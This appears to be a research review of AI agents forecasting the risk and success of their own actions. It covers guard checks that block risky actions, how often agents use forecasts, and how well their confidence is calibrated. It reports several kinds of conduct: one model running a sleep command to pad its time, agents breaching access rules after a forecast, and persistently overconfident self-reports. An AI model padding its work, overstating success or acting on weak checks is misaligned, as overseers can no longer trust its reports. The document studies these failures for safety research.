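Accuracy can stay level or rise while recall falls, if the forecaster also raises fewer false alarms. The table shows an invented case in which 10 of the 100 actions at each horizon are risky.

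| | Horizon 1 | Horizon 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions flagged (of 10) | 8 | 3 |
| Safe actions flagged (of 90) | 6 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Precision | 57% | 75% |
| Recall | 80% | 30% |

At horizon 6, this forecaster misses five more risky actions but raises five fewer false alarms, so its accuracy doesn't change and its precision improves. A model that warns only when its confidence is fairly high will show this pattern if its confidence is lower for more distant actions.

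If the false alarms stayed the same, the drop in recall would lower accuracy by only five points, because few of the actions are risky. An operator who chose a predictor by its accuracy could therefore pick one that misses more of the risks. Zhao and colleagues found that recall was more stable across horizons for some less accurate models than for the more accurate ones.

Predicting the intermediate steps first didn't reliably help. At horizon 6, with all the rules available, Qwen3.5-27B was more accurate predicting step by step than forecasting directly, but its recall and risk consistency were lower. Errors in the predicted steps can accumulate. Supplying all the rules could improve recall and risk consistency, but it didn't always produce the highest accuracy.

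### Scoring against one recorded future

Scoring each forecast against what the recorded agent did next can lower recall even for a perfect forecaster, because the agent could have continued differently. Suppose an agent that has just opened the report would publish personal details as its third action in 30% of possible continuations. A forecaster that estimates this probability exactly, but must answer yes or no, will be right most often by answering "no". Over many such cases, its accuracy would be 70% and its recall zero. At later steps, the agent could have taken more possible paths, so fewer harmful actions have a probability above 50%. Some of the fall in recall may therefore come from uncertainty about what the agent will do, rather than from poor forecasting.

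Repeated continuations from the same point, as in ProbGuard, could separate the two, but Zhao and colleagues had only one continuation for each point.

The test also gives too much weight to the exact timing of the harm. If the agent rereads its draft before publishing, the harm moves from the third action to the fourth. A forecast of harm at horizon 3 then counts as a false alarm, although the warning was useful. A guard mainly needs a forecast of whether harm will occur at any point in the next few actions, which this test doesn't score.

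The actions tested also differ between horizons. Zhao and colleagues leave out points near the end of a trajectory, where there is no action five places later to predict. Horizon 6 therefore covers only earlier points in longer trajectories, where risky actions may be more or less common. Predicting the same action from different distances, as Wang, Gao and colleagues did in their rollout tests, would make the comparison fairer.

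### Letting the forecast block actions

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether forecasts made agents safer. Four models worked on the tasks under three conditions: without forecasts, with forecasts available on request, and with a mandatory check before each eligible action. The check blocked actions with a high predicted risk and prompted the agent to revise them. By default, each model made its own forecasts using SafePred's direct method.

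The table gives the safety score followed by the task completion score on HarnessAudit, both from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent breaks limits on tools, data or the flow of information. The completion score gives partial credit.

| Agent | No forecast | Optional forecast | Enforced check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81 / 83.63 | 73.40 / 84.42 | 85.10 / 82.41 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51 / 88.07 | 70.12 / 88.21 | 72.20 / 88.16 |
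| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41 / 85.69 | 62.54 / 84.22 | 74.50 / 77.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.51 / 89.81 | 75.12 / 83.31 | 78.29 / 85.15 |

Enforced checks raised all four safety scores but lowered completion for three agents. GPT-5.6 Terra gained nearly six points on safety and lost nearly five on completion. Optional forecasts raised two safety scores and lowered the other two.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report three results for Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts, with safety scores ranging from 76.81 to 78.79. Differences of two or three points, including Gemini's gain from enforced checks, are therefore weak evidence of an effect. Enforced checks raised Qwen's safety score by 8.3 points when Qwen made its own forecasts, by 2.7 when Gemini-3.7-Flash made them, and by 3.7 when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did.

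Results on the household tasks were worse. The share of attempts that completed the task and passed the safety checks rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three agents. With enforced checks, the models also processed an average of 6.3 times as much text on HarnessAudit and 3.2 times as much on the household tasks.

### Safer scores from wrong forecasts

A higher safety score doesn't prove that the forecasts were accurate. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing the forecasts before the agent and the check received them. When they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text, Qwen's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. But the check still used the original judgement of whether each action was risky. Qwen's safety gain therefore didn't depend on relevant explanations, though it may have depended on the risk judgements.

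The researchers then reversed the judgements too, so that the check blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. The table compares the reversed judgements with ordinary forecasts and with a version that ran each action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the real result. Each cell gives safety followed by completion.

| Information given to the check | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
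|---|---|---|---|
| None (no check) | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Ordinary forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Real result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

All three agents had their highest safety scores in this table when the forecasts were reversed. They also completed very little, and an agent that does almost nothing has few chances to break a rule.

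The publication example shows how this can happen. Suppose a forecaster flags 80% of risky actions and 10% of safe ones, and a block ends the attempt. The agent leaks the personal details only if two safe actions and one risky action pass the check, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 16%. If the forecasts are reversed, so that 20% of risky actions and 90% of safe ones are flagged, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.8%, because the agent rarely gets as far as publishing. If the draft contains no personal details, all three actions are safe, and the agent completes the task 73% of the time with ordinary forecasts and 0.1% of the time with reversed ones.

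Comparing the guard with one that blocks the same number of actions at random would show how much the forecasts contribute, but Zhao and colleagues didn't include such a guard. The completion scores do show that ordinary forecasts are much more useful than reversed ones, since Qwen gained eight points on safety and lost only one on completion.

The last row of the table suggests that better information can help some agents. With real results instead of forecasts, Gemini's safety score rose by ten points and its completion score didn't fall. Qwen's and GLM's safety scores didn't improve. Gemini still committed some violations, partly because the real result of one action doesn't show what the agent will do next.

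The predicted risk can also fall when the danger hasn't changed. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The predictor warned of the danger, the check blocked the action, and the agent tried to switch off the strip as the predictor had suggested. The strip had no switch the agent could use, so the agent proposed pouring again. The predictor now put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The check let the agent pour, and the attempt failed on both safety and task completion.

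### Agents that don't use their forecasts

When consulting a forecaster is optional, the agent has to recognise when it needs one. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on HarnessAudit, agents requested a forecast in 25–47% of attempts. On the household tasks, they did so in at most 16%, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After a forecast on HarnessAudit, agents changed their action in 88–95% of recorded cases, but the rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0–20%. The rate was zero for GPT-5.6 Terra, so the small rise in its safety score with optional forecasts probably didn't come from correcting unsafe actions.

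Sometimes agents treated a forecast as permission to act. In one case, an agent was about to file a compliance report that it couldn't withdraw, so it asked for a forecast first. The predictor found no violations, and the agent filed the report. The benchmark's evaluator then recorded a breach of an access rule.

An earlier experiment removed forecasting errors by giving agents a simulator that exactly copied the environment, so they could try an action there and see what it would do. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, January 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of interactive task, including navigation, moving objects with a robot arm, and a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model used the simulator at least once, and its success rate with and without access.

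| Model | Used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

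Only the two GPT-5 models did better with the simulator, by one or two points. Llama-4-Maverick used it in almost every task and lost eight points, more than the loss of "up to 5%" given in the paper's abstract. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell further. Since the predictions were correct, the losses must have come from how the agents used the simulator.

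Some agents kept simulating and revising their plans without making progress, while others misread the simulated result. Qian and colleagues put the rate of misuse at about 15%. Agents that simulated more often within a task were less likely to succeed. The researchers take the repeated simulation as a sign of confusion, but harder tasks could cause both more simulation and more failures.

The models also answered questions about images and could use a video generator to show them imagined scenes. GPT-5 never used the generator, and only the two Llama models used it for more than 10% of questions. Access to it hardly changed the results, and its pictures could be wrong or unclear. Agents often used it to confirm an answer they had already chosen, so a plausible picture could reinforce a mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several possible answers and compare them,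 much as WebDreamer improved its choices by comparing the predicted results of different clicks.

All nine models are now well out of date, and none of the tasks tested whether an agent would avoid harming someone. The newer models that Zhao and colleagues tested also requested forecasts in fewer than half of their attempts, so the low use of forecasts seems to have persisted. Forced interventions can lower performance even when the forecasts are good. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* reports that a model that predicted task failure with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered one agent's performance by 26 percentage points when its warnings triggered interventions.

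## Forecasting success on a whole task

Before language models worked as agents, researchers asked whether a model could tell which questions it would answer correctly. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called the probability that a model would answer a question correctly P(IK), for "I know". They gave models of up to 52 billion parameters an extra output for P(IK) and trained it on each model's own results. The model wrote 30 answers to every question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the ideal forecast was two thirds.

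The table gives the AUROC and Brier score of forecasts by two versions of the largest model, one trained on trivia alone and the other on the first four kinds of question. Neither was trained on the maths word problems.

| Questions | Trained on trivia | Trained on four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
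| Short Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

The version trained on trivia was well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other kinds. It separated the arithmetic problems it could solve from those it couldn't almost as well as the other version did, but its Brier score was more than four times as high. On story completion, it gave low forecasts throughout and scored worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. When it misjudged its chances on unfamiliar questions, it was usually underconfident.

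A model can forecast its own success well using only what it has learned about which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues tested this possibility with two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. The differences were modest, so a sense of general difficulty may account for much of the models' skill.

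Calibration on questions varies between models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions in July. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a calibrated random guesser. Newer models weren't always better calibrated, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated.

An agent's success also depends on what its tools return and on many choices it hasn't made yet. Kaddour and colleagues therefore replaced P(IK) with P(IS) ("I succeed"), the probability that the agent will complete the whole task.

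### Forecasts for single coding tasks

In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested how well Llama, GPT and Claude models forecast their own success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They asked each model for its probability of solving each task in one attempt, and separately had it attempt the task. In the instructions, they warned that failing after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake.

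Every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and more capable Llama and GPT models did no better than older ones. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability increased, and AUROC appeared to rise, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

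The fall in overconfidence across the Claude models is weaker evidence of growing self-knowledge than it looks. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models by their average score on four benchmarks, including BigCodeBench itself. A model that solves more BigCodeBench tasks has less room to overestimate its success, so overconfidence can fall as rank rises even if the forecasts stay the same. Higher scores don't guarantee this, though, since the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

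### Contracts with a penalty for failure

The second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying one dollar for a correct solution and charging one dollar for a wrong one. For each contract, the model gave a forecast and then accepted or declined. Its context included its earlier decisions and the results of the contracts it had accepted. The researchers ran 512 such sequences, one for every possible order of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks.

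Half of all the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepted or declined all of them would expect to earn nothing. In general,

expected profit per contract = ½ · (share of solvable contracts accepted) − ½ · (share of unsolvable contracts accepted).

A model that chose perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts, and its expected profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.5 and the other Sonnet models also earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start, but Claude Opus 4, a larger model, did worse than all the Sonnet models. No model fully corrected its overconfidence. Every model's mean forecast stayed above 50%, although it could complete only half of the tasks.

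The profits rose mainly because models declined more contracts. Their AUROC improved only slightly. A model that accepts every contract makes no use of the differences between its forecasts. If it starts to decline the contracts with the lowest forecasts, it might accept 70% of the solvable ones and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and so earn 20 cents per contract without getting better at telling the two apart.

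Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about learning from experience. The researchers told the models in the instructions that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, so the models didn't have to draw that conclusion themselves. The researchers also built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that none had solved, so a model could choose well by judging how hard a task was for language models in general.

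### Rational choices from inflated forecasts

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the model's decisions were consistent with its forecasts. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a forecast threshold above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

The thresholds also show how a model weighed gains against losses. Let w be its profit so far, u(w) the value it places on that profit, and p the threshold. At the threshold, accepting and declining are equally attractive:

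p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose a model with zero profit accepts only contracts with a forecast above 80%. If u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the equation gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated value rose with profit, as it should for a rational decision-maker, and all the models were risk-averse. The researchers conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the forecasts, but not the best available, because the forecasts were too high.

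Models might also decline tasks because their decisions allow for their forecasts being too high. If a model gives 80% to tasks that it solves half the time, this adjustment would produce the same threshold as an aversion to losses. The experiment does show that models' stated probabilities are closely related to their choices, so the probabilities are worth correcting.

### Forecasts after every tool call

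The third experiment used longer tasks, 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Agents could make up to 70 tool calls per repair and gave a new forecast after each call. Barkan and colleagues tested five OpenAI and five Claude models, counting different reasoning settings as separate models. Hidden reasoning could stay on in this experiment because a model can't complete these repairs without using tools.

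Most models' forecasts did not improve as the agents learned more about the task, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The final forecast, made after the agent submitted its repair, had a significantly higher AUROC than the first in only four of the ten cases: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off.

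The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence increased faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail. This separated the two groups early in the work, but confidence on the failing attempts later caught up. Several Sonnet models recovered some of the difference when asked to reflect on the submitted repair.

Reasoning models did no better than the others on either overconfidence or AUROC, and in some cases did worse. This comparison covers o1, GPT-5.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all now well out of date.

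### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour and colleagues tested three later models in February 2026 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where the average repair changes 107 lines in about four files. A second copy of the acting model made the forecasts. The table gives the mean forecast and then the AUROC.

| Time of forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% / 0.62 | 99% / 0.53 | 64% / 0.64 |
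| 25% of the way through | 67% / 0.53 | 87% / 0.49 | 58% / 0.62 |
| 50% of the way through | 63% / 0.51 | 80% / 0.64 | 37% / 0.52 |
| 75% of the way through | 47% / 0.53 | 67% / 0.64 | 17% / 0.52 |
| After the work | 73% / 0.58 | 77% / 0.51 | 61% / 0.55 |
| After, told to find bugs | 61% / 0.55 | 62% / 0.57 | 47% / 0.64 |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The overconfidence before and after the work is well established, at least for these tasks. The standard forecasts were 34–77 points too high, well above the margin of error in the success rates, which is less than ten points with 100 tasks.

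The AUROC figures are much less certain. For forecasts made before the work, the 95% interval is 0.50–0.75 for GPT and 0.49–0.78 for Claude. For those made after it, the interval is 0.46–0.70 for GPT and 0.42–0.67 for Claude. All four intervals include 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, as well as values that would be moderately useful for picking out successes. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't establish that forecasts are better before the work than after it. The earlier forecasts scored higher in all three models, but if there were no real difference and the models' results were independent, all three would still differ in the same direction one time in four.

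If forecasts do get worse once the work is finished, it may be because a plausible solution reassures the forecaster. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work, the model forecast a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal option. Another copy of the model read the finished code, which looked sound, and raised the forecast to 82%, but the solution failed.

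### Doubt halfway through

At the 75% checkpoint, Claude's mean forecast was 17% and the actual success rate was 27%, so Claude was underconfident by ten percentage points. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's abstract that all results show overconfidence.

This doubt didn't help identify failures. Claude's confidence fell during 97% of attempts and GPT's during 71%, but the forecasts for successes and failures stayed within about five points of each other. Claude's confidence fell more on attempts that succeeded (46 points) than on attempts that failed (38 points), the opposite of what should happen if falling confidence signalled failure. That difference is barely statistically significant and is one of three such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

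The Claude models in the earlier SWE-bench Verified experiment became more confident as they worked. The two studies used different versions of Claude and different tasks, but the source of the forecasts may also matter. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself. Kaddour and colleagues asked a second copy to review the unfinished work, with a list of things to consider that included signs of confusion. A reviewer with those instructions may give a repair a lower chance of success just because parts of it are still missing.

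In a small test on 25 tasks, researchers examined whether models favour their own work. GPT's mean forecast of success was 74% for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, which the researchers interpret as a preference for its own. But Gemini also gave GPT's repairs higher forecasts, at 91% compared with 72% for its own. GPT succeeded more often in the main experiment, so both models may have recognised that its repairs were better.

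### Telling the model to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues reduced the overconfidence by changing the reviewer's instructions. They told the model to look for edge cases, gaps and other faults, and report them before giving a probability, rather than just asking it whether the repair was correct. One failed repair was a one-line change that added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave it 25%.

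The new instructions lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

A lower ECE could mean that the reviewer finds real faults or that it is gloomier about everything. To separate the two, the researchers compared how far the forecasts fell on failed and successful repairs:

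| Model | Fall on failed repairs | Fall on successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 12 points | 11 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 points | 5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 points | 8 points |

The instructions lowered GPT's forecasts by almost the same amount for good and bad repairs, so they barely helped it tell the two apart. Gemini and Claude seem to have found some real faults, but neither difference is statistically significant.

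If all that's needed is a shift, a formula can do it better. Platt scaling, which cut the ECE of GPT's ordinary forecasts to 0.01, replaces each forecast f with

1 / (1 + e^−(a·f + b)),

where a and b are chosen to fit past outcomes. GPT's rescaled forecasts lie mostly near its success rate of 35%, in the same order as before, so the AUROC doesn't change. On a harder set of tasks with a success rate of 15%, the same formula would give forecasts that were about 20 points too high, unless the original forecasts also fell.

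Even the bug-finding forecasts had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast would. Claude's scored 0.26, while forecasting 27% for each of its repairs would have scored 0.20. For Gemini, the corresponding figures are 0.51 and 0.17. On these tasks, the forecasts hardly differed between good and bad repairs, so they would be of little help to a user choosing which repairs to accept.

### Newer models

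The most recent test of forecasts made before starting a task is from Suvarna and colleagues in October 2026. They compared the large open model GLM-5.2 with two 9-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen trained for command-line work. They tested the models on TBLite, a set of 100 mostly easier command-line tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 harder ones. The table gives the mean forecast, followed by the actual success rate over 32 attempts per task.

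| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 77% / 62% |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 56% / 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 63% / 22% |

GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident model. Its mean forecasts were 13 and 15 points too high, compared with 22–41 points for the small models. Most of this advantage on TBLite comes from its higher success rate, which was 31 points above Qwen's, while its mean forecast was only six points higher. Tmax-9B's success rate on TBLite was 13 points higher than that of the Qwen model it was built from, and its mean forecast was three points lower. A model can therefore become less overconfident by succeeding more often, without getting much better at estimating its own limits.

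All three models forecast lower success rates on the harder benchmark. Their actual success rates fell by more than their forecasts did, so their overconfidence grew by two or three points.

No published study appears to have tested such forecasts by the leading commercial models released since mid-2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The nearest evidence is a test of monitoring in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 parts of the records of about 200 agent runs and asked them to identify runs that were failing or had stopped making progress. Their AUROC was 0.49–0.57, no better than guessing. A simple statistical model using the same parts of the records reached 0.62 for failures, so the records contained some information that the language models missed.

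The same paper suggests that models' forecasts rely partly on what they already believe about which agents are stronger. When asked to match two result curves to two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 62% of the time and Claude Opus 5 was right 68% of the time if the agent models were named. Without the names, their accuracy fell to 56% and 55%.

### When confidence becomes informative

In some kinds of work, agents do recognise their failures once they have finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as research agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents stated their confidence at every step. The mean AUROC of this confidence was only 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, but it reached 0.85 at the end.

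Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find, 87% of attempts included at least one change, and the average was 8.5 per attempt. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported 70% confidence while searching for headmasters who became ambassadors, but that search didn't produce the answer and the agent abandoned it. Confidence was only weakly related to the outcome before an agent's last change of direction and became more informative afterwards.

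This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from the effect of progress, because the steps after the last change of direction are also closer to the end. An agent near the end may have found a page that confirms its answer, whether or not it changed direction earlier. While the agent is still working, an observer also can't know which change will be its last or when it is halfway through.

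The length of an attempt can help predict failure. In Hathidara's recordings of a Qwen2.5-7B agent in three simulated environments, a predictor using only the step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.79–0.86, compared with 0.46–0.58 for the untrained agent's stated confidence.

The 0.85 for finished searches is higher than the 0.51–0.58 for finished repairs in the SWE-bench Pro experiment. Different models and methods may account for part of the gap, but failures in these searches may also be easier to detect. A research agent can check an answer against each clue in the question, and may detect that it has found nothing convincing. A software repair can look complete and still fail a test hidden from the agent. Results from AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, support this explanation. Failed attempts there also often show no obvious sign of error, and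 *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.72 for the confidence that four models stated after finishing.

Models can also compare several finished attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. Suvarna and colleagues had models choose the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B on each TBLite task. A random choice would succeed 42% of the time and a perfect one 85%. Qwen's own picks succeeded 54% of the time, and GLM-5.2's picks from the same attempts succeeded 65% of the time. Qwen could tell its good attempts from its bad ones better than chance, although it had overestimated its success by 38 points before starting.

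### Forecasts of running time

Agents can also forecast how long a task will take, which matters to a user who has a deadline or pays for computing time. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to estimate their running time on 68 tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. The typical estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The abstract reports a general overestimate of 4–7 times, but the two small open models guessed too low, at 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time, and their estimates did not correlate significantly with how long the tasks took.

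A model has little basis for estimating how long a task will take it. Its training data includes a lot about how long people take to write code, but its own speed depends on the hardware, the network and the number of other users. According to Garikaparthi, the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on one system and 20 on another.

Predicting which of two tasks will take longer doesn't require knowing the hardware, but the models did poorly at this too. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was faster. This suggests it judged time by apparent difficulty, but the evidence is thin. If the models guessed at random, a given model would do this badly about 3% of the time, and at least one of the four would about 12% of the time. The other three models scored 45–55%. Some pairs were also very close, such as a coding task that took 9.4 seconds and a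 logic puzzle that took 10.1.

The errors persisted in six longer tasks that required tools, where estimates were off by a factor of 5–10. After finishing, GPT-4o estimated that ten-minute tasks had taken 30 seconds.

In October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. The agents were Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, each running in its developer's coding program with access to a clock. Most of their forecasts of how long a task would take were again too high, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own work will take (the planning fallacy). Estimates the agents made after the work depended heavily on timestamps and other clues in the record. When these clues were removed, the typical error became five times as large for Sol, 2.5 times for Astra and 1.9 times for Fable.

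Running time differs from success in that an agent can make a forecast come true by stopping early or waiting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this control by asking agents to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. They measured the typical deviation as

exp((1/N) Σ |ln(t_i / T_i)|),

where t_i is the actual time and T_i the requested time, so that taking half as long and twice as long both count as a factor of two. The last column of the table compares runs of the same task.

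| Agent | Within 5% of the request | Typical deviation | Increase in time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18× | 12.1× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77× | 5.0× |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86× | 1.9× |

Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to take. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requests and stopped early on 89% of the longest. It adjusted more to the requested time on open-ended work, such as improving a program's score, where there was always more to do.

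Astra kept to the requested time far more closely, but it didn't always spend that time working. In 14 of 158 runs whose records were clear enough for the researchers to classify, it appeared to have finished the task and then ran a sleep command.

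## Making an agent's confidence track the outcome

In the calendar case, an agent could rightly be 95% confident that it had found the Thursday meeting and still fail the task because of the second calendar. A user who sees "confidence: 95%" in the log can't tell whether the number refers to the step or the task.

Lin and colleagues, in their survey of uncertainty in agents, define calibration separately for each. Let c_t be the agent's confidence in step t, and let Y_t be 1 if that step achieves its own aim and 0 if it doesn't. Step calibration requires

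P(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p.

Let R̂(h_t) be the forecast, after step t, that the whole task will succeed, and let Y be the final outcome. Trajectory calibration requires

P(Y = 1 | R̂(h_t) = r) = r, for each t separately,

among the attempts that last at least t steps. Without the condition "for each t separately", forecasts that are too low early on and too high later could cancel out and pass as calibrated.

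### From steps to the whole task

As the coin example showed, multiplying calibrated step forecasts doesn't always give the right forecast for the task. If the task needs two steps to succeed, with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between them, the true probability is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, each step succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts, and the agent always gives each step an 80% chance of success. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but multiplying them gives the task a 64% chance of success, which is correct only if the steps are independent. If the same 20 attempts fail at both steps (ρ = 1), 80 attempts succeed. If no attempt fails at both (ρ = −0.25), 60 succeed.

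Multiplying the steps' chances of success also assumes that one failed step makes the whole task fail, although an agent can often retry. One could instead count a step as successful if the task can still succeed afterwards. The product then gives the task's chance of success if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, but estimating those chances is as hard as forecasting the whole task.

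Lin and colleagues measured how much steps depend on each other in ALFWorld, the household simulator, where a planner can count how many actions remain to the goal. They counted a step as correct if it didn't increase that number. With Qwen3.5-9B as the agent, 62% of attempts contained no wrong step after 20 steps. Multiplying the success rates of the steps, as if they were independent, gives 49%, so wrong steps tended to occur in the same attempts. The published figures also imply that about a quarter of the failed attempts contained no wrong step, since an agent can use up its 50 steps without moving away from the goal.

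Dependence between answers may still be a smaller problem in practice than overconfidence in each answer. In a separate test on chains of four questions, the expected calibration error was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the product of their confidences. In the one condition with measurable dependence, overconfidence in the single answers shifted the product by 47 points, while dependence shifted it by five.

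### Forecasts that don't fall as time runs out

The ALFWorld agents stated both kinds of confidence at every step. The table gives the average error in percentage points, with a plus sign for overconfidence. "Early" means the first ten steps and "late" the last ten of the 50 allowed.

| Agent | Task success | Step confidence: early / late | Task forecast: early / late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −23 / −31 | −12 / +42 |
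| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | −11 / −13 | +30 / +83 |

Late in an attempt, both agents underestimated how many steps they would take and greatly overestimated their chances of finishing. Llama's mean forecast of its chance of finishing must have been at least 83% at that stage. The forecasts did not reflect how little time is left in an attempt still running after 40 steps.

Forecasts also became too high as shorter tasks progressed. Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles, in at most six steps each. Its forecasts of task success were 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. A single rescaling fitted to all steps cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed the errors at late steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 72% of the same questions correctly, compared with Qwen's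 66%, but its ECE was 0.248, about twice Qwen's before rescaling, and it was overconfident at every step.

### A predictor fitted to the finished record

One remedy leaves the agent alone and fits a separate predictor to records of its work. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, start from the probability that the language model gave to each token it wrote. They turn these probabilities, along with the length of the record, into 48 features of four kinds:

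- how the model's certainty changes from one step to the next;
- how much it varies within a step;
- how certain the model was in the first and last steps;
- how many steps the attempt took and how long they were.

A logistic regression converts the features into a probability of success by passing their weighted sum through an S-shaped curve. In one version, the fitting procedure also discards features that contribute little.

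The researchers tested the method on three sets of factual questions (SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA), four sets of reasoning and expert questions (MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE), and GAIA, a set of tasks for assistants that use tools. The table gives the ECE, Brier score and AUROC for three of these eight sets.

| Benchmark | Agent's stated confidence | Token probabilities in the last step, rescaled | All 48 features | Selected features |
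|---|---|---|---|---|
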